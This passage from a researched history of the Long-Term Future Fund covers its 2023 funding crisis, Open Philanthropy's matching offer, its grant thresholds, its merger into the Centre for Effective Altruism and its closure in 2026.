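EV had also commissioned its own investigation from the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of Bankman-Fried's fraud. EV did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check how Mintz reached this conclusion.

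### Lawyers and the LTFF's eligibility rules

The LTFF's payout report in the summer of 2023 included three appendices requested by its legal team. They covered how the fund set stipends, who was eligible for grants, and why it paid people to learn new skills. Applicants had to show they had the skills for their proposed work. They generally also needed either a project likely to improve humanity's long-term prospects or a plan to prepare for work in an area such as AI safety or biosecurity. The appendix on learning new skills linked these grants to the fund's charitable purposes.

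One rule confused readers because it seemed to exclude senior people. It described suitable applicants as people who were early in their careers, were considering a career change, or had "several years of experience". Zhang replied that the fund welcomed anyone with a relevant project, and explained that parts of the text were a compromise between the LTFF and others at EV.

EV expanded its legal team after FTX failed, so the collapse may have led to closer review of the fund's rules. But neither the appendices nor Zhang's explanation mentions FTX, and a charity that pays individuals has reason to document its criteria anyway.

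### The break-up of EV

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations. EV said that FTX's collapse had made much clearer the drawbacks of keeping so many projects in one legal structure. It expected the change to take one to two years, but the process took longer. By mid-2025 the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and several others had left, while EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism remained. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) states that the charity expects to close in 2026 or later.

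According to the same accounts, EA Funds began merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism on 1 July 2025 instead of becoming independent on its own, and the Centre agreed to cover its operating deficit of £141,442. On 30 June, EV UK still held £3,962,294 of EA Funds' grantmaking money. EV UK expected its remaining projects to leave within a year. The LTFF therefore belongs to the Centre in 2026, but the accounts do not show whether its money has legally left EV.

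## Replacing lost income and separating from Open Philanthropy

While EV dealt with the FTX estate, the LTFF was running out of money. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, the amount needed to maintain the funding bar it had set in late 2022. On 3 July it had $992,870 left and was receiving only about $120,000 a month in donations. At those rates, the reserve would have lasted about five weeks.

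Giving had fallen substantially. If Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the $7.4 million the fund received in 2022, other donors gave about $370,000 a month that year, roughly three times the 2023 rate. That figure includes any gifts from other institutions, so individual giving may have fallen less.

In their August appeal, Zhang and Parikh attributed much of the decline to the FTX crash and the larger funding gaps it left at other longtermist organisations, which needed money from the same donors. They guessed that falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies explained part of it. A few weeks earlier, in an organisational update for EA Funds, Parikh had mentioned only the markets as a cause, though he added in a footnote that he had spent relatively little time keeping up with donors.

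Nobody published data that could separate these causes. The market explanation looks weakest for the summer of 2023, when donations were still low even though Parikh was already hoping that recent market trends would bring donors back. Competition from other groups fits the timing better. The fund's neglect of fundraising probably mattered too. In the comments on EA Funds' update, staff estimated that they spent about 100 times as long evaluating grants as raising money.

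A LessWrong user called sapphire wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety funding really advanced AI capabilities. That gift would have been about half of what the fund expected from all its donors over six months. Another commenter described the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund as a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and EV to hand out to friends, then conceded that this might be outdated or unfair to the LTFF.

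### Grants on hold

That summer the LTFF put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar. Bergal called this a temporary response to uncertainty about income and expected to make several of the grants once the fundraising was over. Meanwhile, the managers tried to refer these applications to other funders. Zhang acknowledged in the question session hosted by Linch and colleagues that this made applicants wait longer.

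The fund announced the hold in its public payout report, but some applicants didn't know about it. One commenter had just spoken to an applicant who hadn't heard of the hold, and the commenter suspected it was why the applicant had received no response. Another person had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and received no reply. The fund apologised for missing the emails and said that an explanation should just have arrived.

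The hold was a different measure from the higher standard of late 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which Zhang and Parikh published in August 2023, explained the scoring behind both. Managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average is above a threshold, which had changed twice:

| Period | Threshold | Cost of funding everything above it for six months |
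|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | about $7.5M |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | about $5M |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | between $1M and $5M |

The cost estimates are based on applications continuing to arrive at the rate and quality of early 2023. The fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months under the old threshold, because it had received fewer good applications then.

Bergal had based the late-2022 standard on how much money the whole longtermist field had and what else needed it. The rise to 2.9 reflected the LTFF's own shortage of cash. The managers still thought a grant scoring 2.7 was worth making, but they could not pay for it.

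Zhang described a common type of borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a top university who has shown some interest in catastrophic risks, has above-average but not exceptional ability, and proposes a project that the managers don't find compelling. He thought the median application of this kind would have passed narrowly before November 2022, then fallen slightly short of the 2.5 threshold. By August it would have fallen far short.

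### What the money would buy

To show donors what their gifts would pay for, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Zhang then picked some applications at random from each price range, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional grants.

With $1 million for six months, roughly what it had in reserves and firm promises, the fund might pay for:

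- a year of research on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) by someone with a doctorate in machine learning, for $120,000
- six months for a technology policy consultant to advise a US think tank on a new division for existential risk, for $50,000
- four months for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety, for $7,500.

With $5 million, it might also pay for:

- nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on AI safety evaluations with a senior researcher, for $75,000
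- a Spanish translation of a blog series about AI and the long-term future, for $15,000
- two weeks for a legally trained researcher to study how antitrust law affects cooperation between AI companies on safety, for $2,500.

These descriptions don't make clear why the graduate's evaluations work should rank below the physics student's change of career. One reason is that they leave out most of what the managers knew about each applicant, which counted heavily. Another is that the managers scored carefully only near the threshold, so the order of the strongest applications is unreliable. A commenter pointed out that choosing example grants without regard to size makes small grants look more typical of the spending than they are, and the fund agreed.

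Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, many of them from SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had just begun. He was unsure about funding beyond about $2 million. He had reservations about the fund's future and had not been raising money for it publicly.

### Why Open Philanthropy changed its support

A participant in the question session asked why Open Philanthropy didn't pay for such promising projects. Habryka mostly cited staffing. He estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people, while Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. He doubted that team could take on the LTFF's volume as well. Parikh added that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped less than one might expect,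 because Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but couldn't afford.

Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy staff approached Parikh with proposals for separating the fund from Open Philanthropy. Parikh wrote in the EA Funds update that both sides had become keener on a visibly independent grantmaker since the Future Fund shut down. From around the start of August, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million each for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

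Parikh hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and feel freer to disagree with it. EA Funds could also support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. He had noticed some managers giving Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he or even the Open Philanthropy employee responsible for EA Funds thought necessary.

Zabel said Open Philanthropy wanted the two funds to depend less on its opinion of them, while giving them time to find other supporters. The match would add to the influence of outside donors who had judged the funds for themselves, and Zabel warned readers not to take it as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage other grantmakers who might notice what it missed, but also to save its money for the projects it thought best. Linch and calebp mentioned another motive, reducing the risk that one organisation would damage the other's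 reputation.

For the same reason, Daniel stepped down as chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund on 2 August, and Bergal planned to step down as chair of the LTFF by the end of October. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let an Open Philanthropy employee chair a fund again, though they could still be ordinary fund managers. Parikh would also stop getting regular advice from Zabel and instead meet with an EV board member from outside Open Philanthropy.

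Under fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public might lead Open Philanthropy to give the LTFF a dollar less and spend it elsewhere, whereas under the match it brought in two more dollars until the cap was reached. But Zabel said that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants, so a donor had to consider what those grants would have achieved. Zhang calculated in a comment that if a dollar of Open Philanthropy's other spending is worth 90% as much as a dollar at the LTFF, moving two dollars gains only 20 cents of value, so the donor's $1 does $1.20 of good. If it is worth 10% as much, the donor's $1 does $2.80 of good.

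Parikh took the match, along with Open Philanthropy's large past grants, as some evidence that it rated the LTFF above its alternatives. MichaelStJules, another commenter, replied that the match might instead be similar to the large final "exit grant" Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its work on criminal justice reform. Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar for grants, and the LTFF might no longer meet it. Even if the LTFF did, Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself, and the departing chairs would have more time to help it do so.

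No one in the discussion replied to this directly. Zabel refused to present the match as an endorsement, and the match came with no commitment beyond six months. Both facts fit the exit-grant reading. But Zabel also said she wanted a second grantmaker with different blind spots, which points the other way, and the EA Funds update left open a later match, plausibly at a lower rate. Both motives could have been present.

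### The six-month sum

Linch and calebp wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, with $6 million for grants ($1 million a month) and $200,000 towards EA Funds' running costs. They expected about $700,000 from donors without any special effort, which the match would raise to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million.

Because of the cap, extra donations would bring in matching money only up to a point. The $700,000 would use $1.4 million of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million, leaving $2.1 million to match a further $1.05 million. Donors would have to supply the last $950,000 alone:

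| | Donors | Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected anyway | $0.70M | $1.40M | $2.10M |
| Extra donations with a match | $1.05M | $2.10M | $3.15M |
| Extra donations after the match runs out | $0.95M | – | $0.95M |
| **Total** | **$2.70M** | **$3.50M** | **$6.20M** |

The appeal therefore asked for $2.7 million in total, $2 million more than the fund expected to receive. Parikh's earlier update for EA Funds had asked for about $1.27 million more than expected. He left out running costs and assumed donations of $120,000 a month, which gave a shortfall of $3.84 million. He then divided by three, as if Open Philanthropy would match every dollar. His plan would have needed about $4 million from Open Philanthropy, half a million over the cap. Under the cap, donors would have had to give about $1.8 million more than expected, even without running costs.

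Donors also asked how urgent the need was. Parikh guessed that $100 in late August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, or about $350 after six months, when the match would have ended. TylerMaule, a commenter, thought it implausible that immediate money was worth so much more, and argued that many of the waiting grants were stipends for 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay half now and the rest when larger donors arrived. Daniel Eth thought delayed payments would create many other problems. Zhang was prepared to borrow against firm promises, but thought the fund should plan as if vaguer ones would not be kept.

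### What donors gave

By 13 September, two weeks after the appeal was published, donations and highly credible promises had reached about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang wrote that the LTFF was no longer "very funding constrained" for the period. But it could spend only about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target. He estimated that this would cover everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier.

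Giving then slowed. By mid-November donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million needed to claim the full match, and the fund was still turning down applications it wanted to accept. It gave a fictional example of such an application, a request for $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to spend six months moving into AI safety. Donations picked up towards the end of the year, as the managers had expected, and by 21 December donors had claimed the full $3.5 million.

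At that point the LTFF had raised at least $5.25 million including the match, against its target of $6.2 million. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its own match.

### Leadership and money after 2023

Replacing Bergal was harder. Zhang wanted a chair with deep technical knowledge of AI alignment who was reliable enough not to hold up others' work. He attributed some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her time was better spent at the fund or at Open Philanthropy. He ruled himself out, partly because he thought he was not reliable enough. Parikh, who already ran EA Funds, later led the LTFF as well.

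The fund was still appealing to donors in December 2024, when its *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argued that its work needed "well over $1M annually", enough for about ten person-years. That figure was a minimum rather than a target, but it was small compared with the $1 million a month the fund had wanted in 2023.

When EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced their merger in 2025, they said that Open Philanthropy had stopped paying for EA Funds' grants and that they didn't expect this to change. The 2023 match therefore had much the same effect on the LTFF's grantmaking as an exit grant, whether or not it was intended as one. Open Philanthropy still paid EA Funds' operating costs, and EA Funds and CEA expected it to continue doing so through its support for CEA.

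The LTFF therefore became only partly independent. Its managers recommended grants, and donors' money stayed restricted to the fund, but after the merger the Centre reviewed each recommendation for legal and other risks. The two organisations acknowledged that projects competing with the Centre might find it harder to get funding, and that they could not entirely remove the managers' possible bias towards the Centre.

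On 11 August 2026 Parikh announced that the LTFF was closing. He explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders now supported AI safety and that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do. He also found the Centre a poor fit for some of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to political advocacy. Such grants could create legal or reputational risks for the Centre, and he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

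A shortage of money was not one of his reasons. The fund had about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023. Its managers decided to distribute about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently launched to help several funders choose grants together. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

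The successor concentrates on AI and is led by Lowe Lundin, with Parikh as an adviser. Lundin works full-time, and appointing a full-time head was one of the remedies abergal had suggested for the LTFF in 2023. In its launch announcement, EA Funds said the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. More than a third of that money went out in the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023.
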